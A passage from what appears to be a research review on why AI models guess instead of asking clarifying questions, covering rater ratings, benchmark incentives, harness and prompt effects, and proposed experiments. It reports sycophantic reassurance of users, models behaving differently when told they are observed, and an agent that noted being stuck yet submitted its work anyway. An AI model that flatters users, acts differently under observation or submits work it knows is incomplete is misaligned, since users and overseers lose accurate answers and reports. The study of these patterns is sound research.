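The Jungle Book request shows how much this could matter. Suppose one user means the 1967 film and another means the 2016 one. Answering "Scarlett Johansson" satisfies only the second user, while asking which film they mean and then answering correctly satisfies both. But a rater who has neither film in mind sees a correct-looking name next to a question, and can't tell that the name would be wrong for the first user.

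Zhang and colleagues say they "speculate" about the cause, and they didn't test their explanation on human raters. They used simulated users, whose preferences depended only on whether the final answer was right. A reward model trained on ratings of single replies was an unreliable guide to which clarifying questions were useful. Using it to choose between questions raised the score of a system built on Llama 2 from 25.9 to 28.3 out of 100, but lowered the score of one built on Llama 3 from 31.5 to 30.9. Ratings based on the finished conversation gave better results. But the reward model was comparing questions with each other, so these results don't show that single-reply ratings favor answers over questions.

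An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives the argument some indirect support. Players in a trivia game saw answers from an AI agent and chose whether to rely on each one or look it up. They gained 1 point for relying on a right answer, lost 1 for relying on a wrong one, and scored 0 for looking it up. When the agent hedged only on its wrong answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time. Raters mark replies down for this kind of phrase, but it helped people who had to act on it and then learned whether they had been right.

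Brooks and colleagues found that people think more highly of those who ask them for advice, which is some reason to doubt that raters look down on whoever asks. But a rater who only reads the conversation has no reason to feel flattered by the question.

Some ratings may not reflect a stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form a view on the spot, based on details of the task. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings concerned harm, but people may be just as unsure what they think of a clarifying question seen out of context.

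A rating experiment could separate raters' dislike of questions from the effect of seeing only one reply. One group would compare a question with an answer, as raters do now. Another group would compare two full conversations of the same length that end with the same correct answer. In one, the assistant asks which film the user means. In the other, the assistant says it will look up the cast, and the user adds the year without being asked.

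| What raters compare | If they think less of whoever asks | If they can't see what a question achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A question and an answer, with nothing after them | The question scores lower | The question scores lower |
| Two full conversations with the same length and ending | The conversation with the question scores lower | Both score about the same |

If both causes operate at once, the gap would shrink in the full conversations but not disappear. Raters should see some of the pairs twice, in a different order, so researchers can tell a consistent dislike of questions from noise. They should also rate the assistant's competence separately from its usefulness, because someone who finds the question useful might still think less of the assistant for asking it. Developers could give the same pairs to the models they use as raters. If a model gave the conversation with the question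 a lower score even though it was shown that both conversations ended the same way, hidden consequences couldn't explain the difference.

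## Why do models trained on similar text differ in how often they ask?

Developers of leading models all train them on the public web, Wikipedia and public code, so the models learn from much of the same writing. If one model asks about most unclear tasks and another never asks, the text they share can't explain the difference, but post-training or the software that runs the model could. This is an argument against imitation being the main reason today's models guess.

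One possible explanation is that the text differs more than it seems. Most leading developers keep their pretraining data secret, and they may license different books, include different amounts of code or filter the web differently. Some also add text written by models, as Alibaba did for Qwen2. A developer that added thousands of customer support transcripts might get a base model that asks more, and outsiders wouldn't know why.

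The argument also weakens the incentive explanation, because developers share benchmarks as well as text. If they all face the same pressure to score well on the same public tests, that pressure can't explain why their models differ. The differences would have to come from each developer's own choices, such as example replies, raters and rewards.

### How much do models differ?

The clearest comparisons use agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took complete tasks from three benchmarks and had a model delete one or two pieces of information from each. They then ran agents on the incomplete tasks to see whether the missing information mattered. Of the 285 tasks they kept, agents always failed 121, got varying results on 94, and reliably worked out what was missing in 70.

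The agents could ask questions of a simulated user, who knew the original task and answered only questions about the deleted parts. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | Tasks with external tools | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 87 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 48 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 79 | 11 |
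| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 18 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 32 | 0 |

On code repair, the rate of asking ranges from 0% to 81% across models. GPT-5.2 asked in most attempts on all three sets, so learning from human text doesn't always leave a model unwilling to ask. GPT-5.2 even asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts where it asked anything, according to a grading model.

Some of these rates look too high. Pu and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 73% of its attempts at the external-tool tasks. But they also report that it asked 186 questions in 300 attempts, so it can't have asked in more than 62% of them. An error of this size wouldn't change the overall pattern.

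How often models asked also depended on the kind of task. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of attempts at office work but only 11% of attempts at code repair, and all four models tested on code repair asked least often there. The shared cause could be imitation, because code files usually contain the finished program without the questions that came before it, or incentives, because code is easy to train on with binary rewards. Some of the drop may also be good judgment, since agents could work out the missing information in 35% of the code tasks but only about 20% of the others.

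*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same models on a selection of the office tasks, with 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The models ranked in the same order as in Pu and colleagues' results, which suggests a real difference between them. But every rate was at least 30 percentage points lower, and Sonnet's was 56 points lower, so the choice of tasks or details of the set-up must have had a large effect.

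### Gaps that appear during the work

The deleted information in those tasks was missing from the request itself. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested gaps that an agent mostly discovers after it has started. Annotators put three to five obstacles into each of 300 tasks, of which half were code repairs and half were database queries. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how quick a stop has to be. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the obstacles in the database tasks by asking, but only 11% when it had to work from the task description without exploring the database.

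The benchmark penalizes both missed questions and needless ones. Recall is the share of obstacles that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a real obstacle. The overall score, called Ask-F1, combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolved 80% of the obstacles but asked 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5%. The results below are in percent.

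| Model | Database recall | Database precision | Database Ask-F1 | Code recall | Code precision | Code Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

GPT-5.2 asked the most in Pu and colleagues' tests, but here the newer GPT models resolved the fewest obstacles. OpenAI may have changed its training between versions, or its models may be good at spotting gaps in a request but miss those that turn up later. Either way, we can't say that one developer's models are generally more likely to ask than another's.

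The models also differed much less on code, where recall ranged from 24% to 36%, than on databases, where it ranged from 14% to 61%. Trinh and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models know general engineering practice so well that they guess from common patterns. This is close to the imitation explanation, except that it doesn't involve a fear of looking bad.

Claude often noticed a problem but didn't resolve it. In 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often acted on false beliefs without noticing anything was missing. So two models' rates of asking can be similarly low for different reasons.

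### The same model in different software

An agent's behavior also depends on its harness, the software that decides what text the model sees and carries out its actions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five models and four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had one complete version and six with something unclear or missing, and each combination ran every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the experiment measured whether they asked, not how well they used the answers.

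The table gives the percentage of runs on incomplete tasks in which the agent asked for information or permission.

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6 | 9.5 | 33.0 | 8.7 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9 | 13.4 | 47.3 | 3.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 13.2 |
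| GLM-5.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 32.1 | 5.9 | 15.0 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 3.0% of runs with OpenClaw and 47.3% with NullClaw. Its training was the same, so training alone can't explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol asked most often with OpenClaw, which suggests that the effect of the harness depends on the model and that the harness alone can't explain the difference either.

NullClaw accounts for most of the harness effect. Models' average asking rate was 26.6% with NullClaw and between 8.5% and 10.7% with the other three harnesses. Without NullClaw, the rate varies more across models (standard deviation 2.7 points) than across harnesses (0.9 points). DeepSeek V4 Pro has the highest average across all four harnesses, but without NullClaw its average falls to 8.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest, at 14.0%. Huang and colleagues compared whole harnesses, so we don't know which feature of NullClaw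 makes models ask more.

Even a short instruction can greatly change how often a model asks. Pu and colleagues added a note to Sonnet 4.5's prompt saying that the user was waiting to answer questions and that it shouldn't guess. The number of questions rose from 186 to 266. With a different note, saying that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure, the number fell to 124.

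Both explanations fit these results, because a model could learn from either text or rewards that questions belong in some settings and not in others. The results count only against the idea that a model is equally reluctant to ask in every setting.

They also make it hard to predict how often a coding agent asks its users questions in practice. Trinh and colleagues note that Claude Code has a tool for asking the user and that Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. How often these agents ask will depend on the model, the instructions that come with those features, and what people request.

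How often agents ask also depends on what information is missing. In Huang and colleagues' study, agents asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing but in only 4.9% when a restriction was missing, such as a rule against opening certain files. In the second case, they finished about as many tasks as when they had full information, but every finished task broke a rule. An agent that hasn't been told about a rule has little reason to ask about it, so the low rate is probably due more to not noticing the gap than to reluctance to ask.

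### Differences in need and timing

Some models may ask less because they need less help. Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of Pu and colleagues' incomplete code tasks in at least one of three attempts, whether or not it could ask questions. GPT-5.2 solved 69% when it couldn't ask and 91% when it could. Sonnet's low rate of asking therefore hurt its results less than we might expect, though it still solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.2 did with questions.

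A question also has to come early enough to help. Gulati and colleagues prevented the model from asking questions and supplied the missing information themselves at different points during the task. They measured each point as a fraction of the steps the model usually took with complete instructions. The table shows success rates on the external-tool tasks, in percent, again counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

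| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 57 |
| After 10% of the usual steps | 78 | 46 |
| After 30% | 50 | 36 |
| After 50% | 44 | 36 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 |
| After 90% | 39 | 25 |
| Never | 40 | 33 |

Learning the goal after 10% of the steps was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it after 70% was no better than never learning it. The benefit of learning inputs fell less steeply with delay. These figures come from only 18 task-model combinations for goals and 28 for inputs. On code repair, learning the goal after 90% of the steps still gave 71% success, compared with 46% for never learning it.

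When the models could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a task on average, and Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%. On the shorter tasks, asking about the goal that late would lose most of the benefit.

This suggests how similar models could come to differ during reinforcement learning. Suppose two models start out asking equally often, but one asks early in a task and the other halfway through. If the reward depends only on the final result, early questions will tend to lead to higher rewards, so training will reinforce asking in the first model and have little effect on it in the second. A small difference in timing could then become a large difference in how often the models ask, even with the same pretraining text and the same reward. None of these experiments tests this explanation.

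### How often models guess at facts

Newer models also differ widely in a related habit, guessing the answer to a factual question they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge from a firm that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model didn't get right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

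Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates are shares of the questions a model didn't get right, not of all its answers. For example, a model with a rate of 59% that got 70% of the questions right would be wrong on about 18% of the total.

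These rates measure how readily models abstain, and a model that readily abstains may still rarely ask. The Gemini 3 models were among those that asked least in Pu and colleagues' tests, while the two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates of guessing here. Because these are different generations, the contrast is only suggestive.

The rate can also change quickly between one company's releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on an earlier set of questions, it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, it fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. People's writing habits can't have changed enough between releases to cause drops this large, so the developers must have changed something, such as the pretraining data or how they trained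 the models.

A model's reasoning setting can also affect how often it guesses, so training isn't the only influence. Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate was 11% at the high reasoning setting and 4% at medium.

Artificial Analysis subtracts points for wrong answers on this test and none for declining, and the test counts towards its main index. This gives developers a public incentive to reduce guessing. Most of the benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey didn't provide one. Every developer has the same incentive, but rates range from 4% to 59%. Developers may differ in how much they care about it or in how they have responded to it.

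### How far do the differences count against imitation?

The differences between models rule out the strongest form of the imitation explanation, that any model trained on human writing becomes reluctant to ask, because GPT-5.2 was trained on human writing and asked more than it needed to. These differences also make imitation less convincing as the main reason one current model asks less than another. Differences in pretraining data might explain some of the variation, but how often a model asks also changes a lot when only the prompt or the harness changes, and developers can choose both.

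The argument is weaker against the idea that models in general ask too little because they imitate people, since comparing models reveals only the causes that differ between them. All six finished models in Jung and colleagues' study rarely asked people to confirm what they meant, and all four models in Trinh and colleagues' study missed most of the obstacles in code. Shared text or shared training methods could explain these common weaknesses.

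Researchers also can't tell where the tendency began by looking only at the finished models. Suppose one model asks a clarifying question for roughly 10% of unclear requests and another does so for roughly 50%. Both might have asked for roughly 5% after pretraining, because questions were rare in their text, and one developer then did much more than the other to encourage them. Or both might have asked for roughly 60%, and post-training then suppressed the habit far more in one model than in the other. The reluctance came from the text in the first case and from post-training in the second, but the finished models ask at the same rates in both. Researchers would need the base models to distinguish the two cases, and most leading developers don't release them.

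## Do models behave as if asking would embarrass them?

Su and Cardie found that models often label a question ambiguous but answer it without asking what the user meant. If models do this because they copied people's habit of saving face, they should ask less often when a person would be embarrassed to ask.

If models have copied people's embarrassment about asking, they should ask fewer questions in front of an audience or a superior. They should ask more when the prompt casts them as novices, because nobody expects a novice to know everything. They should prefer a search tool to a person, since a search engine can't think less of anyone. And they should ask less in languages whose speakers are more reluctant to ask. No published study seems to have tested the predictions about audiences, superiors or novices by counting clarifying questions. The evidence on search tools and languages comes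 from studies designed for other purposes.

### Do models ask when people ask?

A model that closely copied people's reluctance to ask should ask, and stay silent, at roughly the same moments as people do. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) checked this with 100 written conversations between people playing Minecraft, a block-building game. One player, the Architect, could see the target structure but couldn't place blocks. The other, the Builder, followed the Architect's instructions.

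Experts had marked 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "that" or "the red end". The players almost never asked about them, and only one came close to something a player later asked about. But the players readily asked about the task itself, such as what color the blocks should be or which way they should face. The conversations contain 182 such clarifying questions and 218 requests for confirmation, such as "like that?"

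The researchers then gave several models the same conversations up to each of these points and had them write the next message. People asked about none of the 16 ambiguous phrases that referred to something in the game world, while Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five. For example, when the Architect wanted a tower "on top of the red end", Llama asked which end that was. Madge and colleagues also report that the models asked fewer questions about the task than people did, and that they never placed blocks first and then asked "like that?" They support these two claims with examples rather than a count.

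So the models tended to ask where people stayed silent and to miss some of the places where people asked, which is hard to explain as close copying. The players don't seem to have stayed silent to save face, since they openly asked about colors and directions. They probably accepted vague phrases without asking because a misplaced block is easy to move. For example, one Builder guessed wrong about "the previous one" and fixed the mistake after the Architect wrote "not the one you just placed".

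The numbers are very small, only one person judged whether the models' questions were relevant, and most of the models were small or old. The models also received the game world as text, so some phrases may have been harder for them to interpret than for the players. The result also doesn't rule out looser copying, in which a model learns roughly how often people ask but not when, as Shaikh and colleagues' Llama 7B base model did in support chats. But the models in the Minecraft test don't seem at all reluctant to ask, since each wrote between 276 and 383 questions at about 440 points in the conversations.

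### Audiences, superiors and novices

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, tested whether GPT-5.2 writes differently when the prompt says that someone is watching. In each of 100 sessions, four copies of the model debated whether AI is conscious. The researchers measured message length, vocabulary variety (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), and how much that variety rose between the first round and the last.

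| What the prompt told the agents | Rise in word variety (%) | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are watching and evaluating | 24.9 | 1,205 |
| Unnamed observers are watching and evaluating | 24.2 | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is watching and evaluating | 22.2 | 1,201 |
| Nobody is watching | 20.6 | 1,198 |
| University researchers are the audience but aren't evaluating | 17.7 | 1,239 |

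Despite the title, the difference in word variety between watched and unwatched agents was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was between agents that university researchers were evaluating and agents with a passive audience of researchers. The agents with a passive audience also wrote messages about 3% longer than the others.

The researchers report that a second run gave nearly identical results, but the match is suspiciously close. In three of the four repeated conditions, the averages agree to a tenth of a percentage point. With only 20 sessions per condition and this much variation between them, the averages from two independent runs would typically differ by a point or two.

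The experiment didn't directly test whether models ask less when watched, because it didn't count questions and the debate had no user who could supply missing information. Even if watched models did ask less, they might not be doing it to save face. A model told that evaluators are watching could behave as it would on a benchmark, where asking a question usually scores 0. A better test would use an audience that doesn't evaluate anyone, or replace a human observer with an automated one.

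Pu and colleagues came closest to testing how models behave with a superior. In their study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more when a note in the prompt described a waiting user and less when it described a busy one. The researchers called these users "Supervisor" and "Busy Executive", but the notes don't mention rank. Each note also says when to ask, so the model may have just been following instructions.

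Barkett (2026) found in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* that rank alone can change what a model does. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano rated how positive film reviews were, saw each other's ratings and could then revise their own. The copy introduced as a "junior trainee" moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the "senior expert and team leader" did so in 24%. When Barkett gave the senior title to a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, both models moved about 75% of the time and the titles made no difference.

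This measures deference, and deferring to an expert can be sensible because the expert is more likely to be right. It also doesn't show whether a trainee would ask more or less. A trainee has little reputation to lose, which should make asking easier, but is also talking to a superior, which should make it harder. Barkett changed the model's rank and the other person's rank at once, but an experiment on questions would have to change them separately.

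In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), agents play characters with four levels of expertise, the lowest being a high school student. But the student's prompt says "ask a lot of questions", so extra questions from the student would only show that the model follows instructions. Xu and colleagues found that models sound less confident when playing a layman, which fits the prediction but doesn't concern questions.

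### Asking a person or searching the web

In *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models had up to ten rounds to answer a question. In each round, they could search the web, ask a simulated user a yes-or-no question or give a final answer. Each of the 210 questions was written to fit a little-known answer and a famous one equally well. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a very fast object and the other side tries to stop it in the air. The description fits baseball, but the answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport. The simulated user knows the details that would identify the right answer, such as that the players hit a plastic puck.

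Deng and colleagues tested seventeen models. The share of rounds the models spent asking ranged from 0.25% for GLM-4.5 to 74% for GPT-4o mini, and was below 35% for all but two. They also tested eight of the models with only one of the two sources of information. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Could only search | Could only ask | Could do both |
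|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 12.4 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

No model scored higher when it could both search and ask than when it could only ask, and adding a search tool roughly halved the scores of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.5. They probably searched in rounds when they would otherwise have asked.

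Face-saving would produce this pattern, but so could training with rewards on search tasks that have no user. Searching was also the more attractive option, because a search returns several results while a question gets only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The annotators had checked that web searches wouldn't settle the questions, but this information wasn't available to the models, and it is often polite to look something up before bothering a person. GPT-4o mini asked in most rounds, so it shows no sign of avoiding the user.

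Deng and colleagues blame overconfidence instead. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 got 20% right when it could use up to 20 rounds, and 40% when the researchers made it ask at least eight questions. So GPT-5 could ask useful questions but stopped too early. It may have stopped because it was already sure of its answer, because its training favored answering, or because it had learned to avoid asking people, but the test can't show which.

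*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because it varies the cost of a search and how often a person is available to answer. But its agents follow fixed rules for when to search or ask, so the results can't show what a model would choose.

### Differences between languages

If models guess to save face, it's not obvious in which languages they should do it most. Dingemanse and colleagues found that speakers of 12 languages asked for clarification often and in the same three ways. More is known about how speakers of different languages express confidence. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Japanese speakers soften statements to avoid seeming too assertive, while speakers of German, Mandarin and Hindi tend to use more words that strengthen a claim. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across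 languages* (2025) suggests that models' overconfidence could vary between languages for this reason. But a model can sound more certain in German than in Japanese and still ask equally often in both.

*ClarQ-LLM* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a rough comparison of how much models and people ask. The researchers wrote 260 test tasks in Chinese and adapted them into English. In one, a customer orders a pizza and garlic bread without giving the type or size, and the model has to find out. The researchers compared the number of questions a model asked with the number of answers in the original human conversation. In its usual chat format, GPT-4o asked fewer questions than there were answers, by 1.17 per task in Chinese and 1.19 in English.

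GPT-4 did differ between languages, but not consistently. With a human customer and the chat format, it asked 1.58 too few questions in English and 1.31 too few in Chinese. With a different prompt format, it asked 0.97 too few in Chinese and 0.43 too few in English. For GPT-4o, the format mattered more than the language, and it asked slightly too many questions in both languages when the researchers changed the format. All of these models had instructions to gather information, so the results don't show whether they would ask less in one language without that instruction.

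There is better evidence that a model can copy the wording of polite self-deprecation. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a small model trained only on Classical Chinese texts, with no preference training. It expressed uncertainty in 8.3% of its replies to questions that its training texts covered and in only 3.5% of its replies to questions that they didn't. A model that was reporting its own ignorance would do the reverse. The likely reason is that the texts are full of courtesies such as "This foolish minister does not know", which the model copied without connecting them to what it knew. This habit would make a model admit ignorance more often, though. We also can't attribute it to the Chinese language itself, since emails and novels have different conventions of politeness from imperial histories.

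### Habits that resemble face-saving

People sometimes defend a claim simply because they made it, and models do something similar. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a multiple-choice question with one of the possible answers, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. Six open models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by 16, 18 or 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in that case, by 8, 11 and 22 points.

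The researchers attribute this to a mistaken inference rather than pride. They think a model treats having written an answer as evidence that the answer is right, because otherwise it would have written something else. The inference fails here because the researchers chose the answers, including the wrong ones. To show that a wish to save face played a part, an experiment would have to find that the gap grew when admitting a mistake was more embarrassing, and this one didn't vary how embarrassing it was.

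The experiment measured confidence and gave the models no chance to ask questions. The effect could still matter in long tasks, where an agent that writes down an assumption early may become too sure of it to check with the user later. But the effect can't explain why a model guesses in its first reply, before it has given any answer.

Refusals offer another comparison, because people usually soften a refusal to protect the other person's feelings. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and analyzed the wording of their refusals. About 90% were explicit, none contained a hedge, and only 3% gave an explanation before refusing. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026.

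Li and colleagues point out that face-saving can protect the speaker's own image as well as the listener's, so blunt refusals could still fit the idea that models copy it from people. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, which often meant criticizing the request, and only 1% said that the model was unable to help. The researchers conclude that models protect their own image as a moral authority at the user's expense.

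A simpler explanation is that developers train refusals deliberately, which would also account for the rapid drop in apologies. The researchers also compared the models with earlier findings about how people refuse, not with people's replies to the same requests. People may be blunt too when someone asks for help with a violent crime. The study shows that post-training can remove a common human courtesy, but it isn't evidence about how often models ask.

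In other settings, models are much gentler with users than people are. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' replies to requests for personal advice with replies written by people. The models offered emotional reassurance in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and used indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%. They also accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people.

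This last result is more relevant to asking than blunt refusals or models' trust in their own answers are, because a question such as "What makes you think he's lying?" challenges the user's account. But a model that avoided such questions would be protecting the user's face rather than its own, and it could have learned to do so from rewards. Cheng and colleagues found that replies that protect the user's face are also rated higher in the data used for preference training.

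### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies varies how embarrassing a question would be while keeping everything else the same. A single experiment could do that and also test the effect of a score, but it would need an open model whose developer has released both the base and tuned versions.

Suppose a model is writing an analyst's next message in a workplace chat. A manager wants a sales summary for either the north or the south region. The prompt says that the analyst's notes don't record which one and that the manager will answer if asked. The missing information is therefore the same every time, and the model doesn't have to work out that something is missing.

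Whether asking would be embarrassing depends on one word in the manager's message, which reads either "It's the region I explained to you yesterday" or "It's the region I explained to Priya yesterday." Asking would reveal that the analyst forgot or wasn't listening in the first version, but nothing bad about the analyst in the second. The manager doesn't say when to ask in either version, which avoids the problem with Pu and colleagues' notes.

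The prompt also explains how a program will score the work and that the manager never sees the score. A correct summary earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. Asking a question deducts 0.6 points in one version and nothing in the other. If the model gets the summary right 90% of the time once it knows the region, guessing scores 0.45 on average. Asking scores 0.9 without the deduction and 0.3 with it, so asking is the better choice only when there is no deduction. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) similarly varies how the prompt describes the cost of a search tool.

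Combining the two messages with the two scoring rules gives four prompts, and both versions of the model would respond to all four. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asks 60% of the time when asking is neither embarrassing nor penalized, 40% when it is only embarrassing, 30% when it is only penalized, and 10% when it is both. Embarrassment then lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, and the penalty lowers it by 30. Training incentives and habits copied from people predict different patterns in these rates.

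| Why models rarely ask | Effect of embarrassment | Effect of the penalty | Tuned version compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| They copied face-saving from text | Fewer questions in both versions | About the same in both versions | Asks about as often |
| Questions are rare in similar text | Little in either version | About the same in both versions | Asks about as often, which is rarely |
| Training rewarded answers over questions | Little in either version | Larger in the tuned version | Asks less in general |
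| Raters disliked questions that looked incompetent | Fewer questions, mainly in the tuned version | About the same in both versions | Asks less, mainly when it's embarrassing |

The prediction about the penalty is the least certain. If training teaches a model to pursue whatever score the prompt describes, the tuned version should ask when questions carry no penalty and guess when they do. But training might instead teach a fixed habit of answering, which would persist even when the prompt says that questions carry no penalty. The only sign that reward had an effect would then be that the tuned version asked less than the base version, and researchers would need checkpoints from between the two to rule out supervised fine-tuning as the cause.

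Before the experiment, people should take the same test to confirm that the wording makes them less willing to ask. Both versions of the model should receive the chat as a plain transcript, and the tuned version should also receive it in its usual chat format. The researchers should choose tasks on which the model asks about half the time when asking has neither drawback, because a model that almost never asks can't ask much less often. At rates near 50%, about 400 conversations per prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. The conversations should cover many different tasks, since 400 repeats of one sales summary would reveal little about how often the model asks in general.

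The experiment could test the prediction about tools by also letting the analyst find the region in a shared calendar, with the same effort as asking the manager. People who worry about their image often look for information elsewhere instead of giving up on it, so a model that had copied them should use the calendar more when the manager's message makes asking embarrassing. If the model had instead learned a general preference for tools from training on search tasks, it would favor the calendar equally in both versions.

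## Which remedy follows from each explanation, and what has worked?

If rewards taught models to guess, developers should change what they reward. If models guess because questions are rare in the text they learned from, developers should add text or example replies that contain good questions. If raters mark questions down, developers should give raters better instructions or let them see how the conversation ends. The table lists these remedies and one way each could fail if the diagnosis is wrong.

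| Suspected cause | Remedy | Possible failure if the cause is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Scores give questions no credit | Reward useful questions, or reward the result of the whole conversation | The model never asks, so the new reward has nothing to reinforce |
| Questions are rare in similar text | Add example conversations or pretraining text with good questions | Later training that rewards only answers removes the habit again |
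| Models copied people's fear of looking ignorant | Train on descriptions of an assistant that asks without embarrassment | The assistant sounds more at ease but asks no more often |
| Raters think less of whoever asks | Tell raters to value useful questions | Raters still can't see whether a question would have been useful |

The first two failures have close parallels in experiments. Li and colleagues' Qwen2.5 7B model never asked for clarification until they added a bonus for asking to its reward. Gao and colleagues found that training with a binary reward eliminated abstention. The same kind of training might also remove a habit of asking that a model had learned from examples.

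### A remedy can work without removing the cause

Rewarding a model for asking useful questions could make it ask more, whether it had been guessing because of earlier rewards or because of the human text it was trained on. An improvement therefore wouldn't show which explanation was right. Similarly, suppose one employee never asks questions because a former boss punished them for it, and another because nobody they grew up with asked any. Paying both for useful questions would probably make both ask more, but it wouldn't show why either had kept quiet.

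A failed remedy is also hard to interpret, because the reward may have been too small or the model may not have known enough to write a useful question.

Removing the suspected cause of guessing tells us more about it than adding something to a model that already guesses, which is what most studies of remedies do. Researchers could train two copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks, rewarding both only for correct answers. A simulated user would reply to one copy's questions, while the other copy would get no replies. If only the copy without replies stopped asking, the lack of a reply would be the cause in that model.

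### Stating the penalty for errors

A test that penalizes wrong answers can state the penalty in the prompt or leave it out. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating it, because the harm from an error varies between uses and the prompt may not otherwise indicate how cautious to be. They gave four models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with a note offering 0, 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining. These credits create the same incentives to guess or abstain as penalties of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer.

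With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stakes rose. The table shows average scores with a one-point penalty. The last column shows scores with the safeguard that makes a model abstain when two of its attempts disagree.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
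| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models. But without the safeguard, each still averaged below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

The safeguard had lowered accuracy on the ordinary test, but when the prompt stated the rules, it raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining has no benefit, the safeguard picked the better of the two attempts instead of abstaining.

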